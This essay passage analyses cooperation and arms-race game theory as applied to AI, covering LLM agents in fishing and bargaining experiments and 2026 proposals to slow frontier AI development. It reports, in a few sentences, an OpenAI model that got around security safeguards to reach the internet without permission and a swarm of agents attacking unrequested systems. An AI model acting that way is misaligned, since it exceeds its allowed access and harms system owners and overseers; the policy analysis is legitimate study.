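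The coalition might also turn on its own members. Once 99 groups can disarm one, 98 of them can disarm another, and they would gain a little each time. Groups that foresaw this might refuse to build the means of disarming others, or secretly arm themselves against it. The majority would have to bind itself as well as the minority, and Fearon thought states find that kind of promise hard to make.

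### AI systems as negotiators

If aligned AI systems do the bargaining, the total depends partly on how well they bargain. Results so far are mixed. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues gave five language-model agents a shared lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever was left at the end of a month doubled, up to that limit, so the agents could have taken 50 tonnes a month between them indefinitely. All but the strongest models fished the lake out, and even the best sustained the fish population in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was critical to the successes. Agents also did much better when the researchers prompted each one to consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as it planned to.

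Better reasoning does not reliably make agents cooperate, even though the fishing failures came mainly from not working out long-term effects. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents contributed to a common pot and could choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Some conventional language models cooperated consistently. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often did worse, because they worked out that they could gain by letting others contribute. This reasoning was correct for each agent individually, just as the lone farm is right to pump hard.

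In bargaining, the style that produces agreements can differ from the one that wins the larger share. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. People choosing an agent to represent them would be tempted to pick a more dominant one, even if they would all be better off with warmer ones.

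These experiments used models that are now well out of date, and the stakes were points. Neither they nor the newer contest experiment by Yao and colleagues can show whether an AI would keep a promise when doing so meant a very large loss, as a matching commitment requires.

### The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were racing each other to build more capable AI. In July, 1,134 of their employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

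In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the plan's direction within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

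On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, which he called infeasible and undesirable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

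Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted 14 days, with the possibility of a longer wait later, and the newspaper saw the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with each other. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained internet access without permission. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

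Anthropic's 14 days are about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei would like the law to require of everyone. This is roughly what the contest model predicts, because a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, so it holds back less than it would if they did the same.

Amodei hopes that restraint will spread by example. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", companies copy each other's safety practices because job candidates, customers and the media reward them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that other companies become much more interested once a few people have done so. This is also a kind of strategy-stealing, and it would raise the total because companies would be copying practices that make AI safer. But it lacks the threat that makes a matching commitment work. Anthropic's waiting period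 is unilateral, so a rival that ignores it gains ground. A conditional promise would be closer to the model, for example to wait 90 days only as long as every other frontier company does. It would also be riskier, since one defector could end everybody's restraint.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying at the front to lead on safety, Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence faster. He thinks this is a bad trade if the "top" that companies are racing toward is still far from safe enough. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field.

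The embedded evaluators would let companies see what their rivals are doing, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to go slower. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator can reveal that a company broke its waiting period, but the other companies still need a reason to believe that the violation will have consequences. Amodei evidently agrees that voluntary steps aren't enough, since he wrote that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance.

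A law would solve the credibility problem, at least within one country, because courts could fine companies that break the rules, and companies wouldn't have to rely on their rivals to punish violations. Enforcement would have to be quick, because if a model can greatly speed up work on its successor, a company that breaks the rules for a few months may gain a lead that no later penalty takes away.

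### Who gains from a slower race

Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This approach is meant to protect the total and leave the shares where they are. Like the proportional peace in the 99-to-1 contest, it appeals most to whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that an unregulated race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A company that expected to catch up would give up more by agreeing, and might ask for something in return.

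David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, goes further and calls the November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argues the rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but that would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses use. For example, a $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. An agreement can therefore protect the total and still move shares toward the parties who designed it. Rules that applied only to the largest models would avoid much of this, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

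In September, Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture. But in Dai's contest, even a player who sincerely wants peace does badly by holding back alone, so we can't tell from a company's refusal to slow down alone whether it would keep a joint agreement. The voluntary delays by Anthropic and OpenAI are some evidence that they are sincere about the proposal, though short delays don't set a company back very much.

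The race also differs from Dai's contest in that his two players keep equal shares throughout, while AI companies overtake each other. A company may therefore race because it expects to win, and the prospect of everyone losing equally won't deter it.

The spending also produces things people want, unlike a burned galaxy. We might expect this to make the race less wasteful, but it depends on who benefits. Suppose each player in Dai's contest gets back a fraction $u$ of whatever it spends, in the form of useful products. Its final wealth is

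$$U_A = 0.5 - a + ua + \frac{a}{a+b}$$

and in equilibrium each player spends

$$a = \frac{1}{4(1-u)}$$

The net loss is $(1-u)a$, which is still 0.25. For example, if players recover half of what they spend, each one spends 0.5 instead of 0.25, recovers 0.25 and ends with 0.75 as before. Competition uses up the entire benefit, at least until the players run out of money. But if the products benefit customers and not the companies that make them, the companies have no reason to spend more. The benefit then adds to the total, so a race that is bad for every company could be good for everyone else.

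Slowing AI development would do harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Christiano estimates that a year's delay would barely reduce the value of the long-run future, but people who are ill now could die because of it.

The strongest case for slowing down concerns danger more than wasted money, so Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between careless teams is a better guide than Dai's contest. Amodei was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If everyone shares that risk, companies that match each other's speed keep their market shares but make the disaster more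 likely.

In Armstrong's model, a leader whose lead is public can be only as careful as that lead allows. Amodei similarly says that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead their companies have over projects in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, the projects that didn't slow down would pull ahead. He proposes protecting the lead with export controls on the technology China needs while seeking an agreement. This may conflict with Fearon's point about shifting power, because a country that expects the controls to leave it further behind has less reason to trust a deal that locks in its position.

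Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House in late September. New laws may follow. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may not welcome one. A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would let each country learn of the other's accidents, but to match the other's restraint, each would also need to know how fast the other is developing AI.
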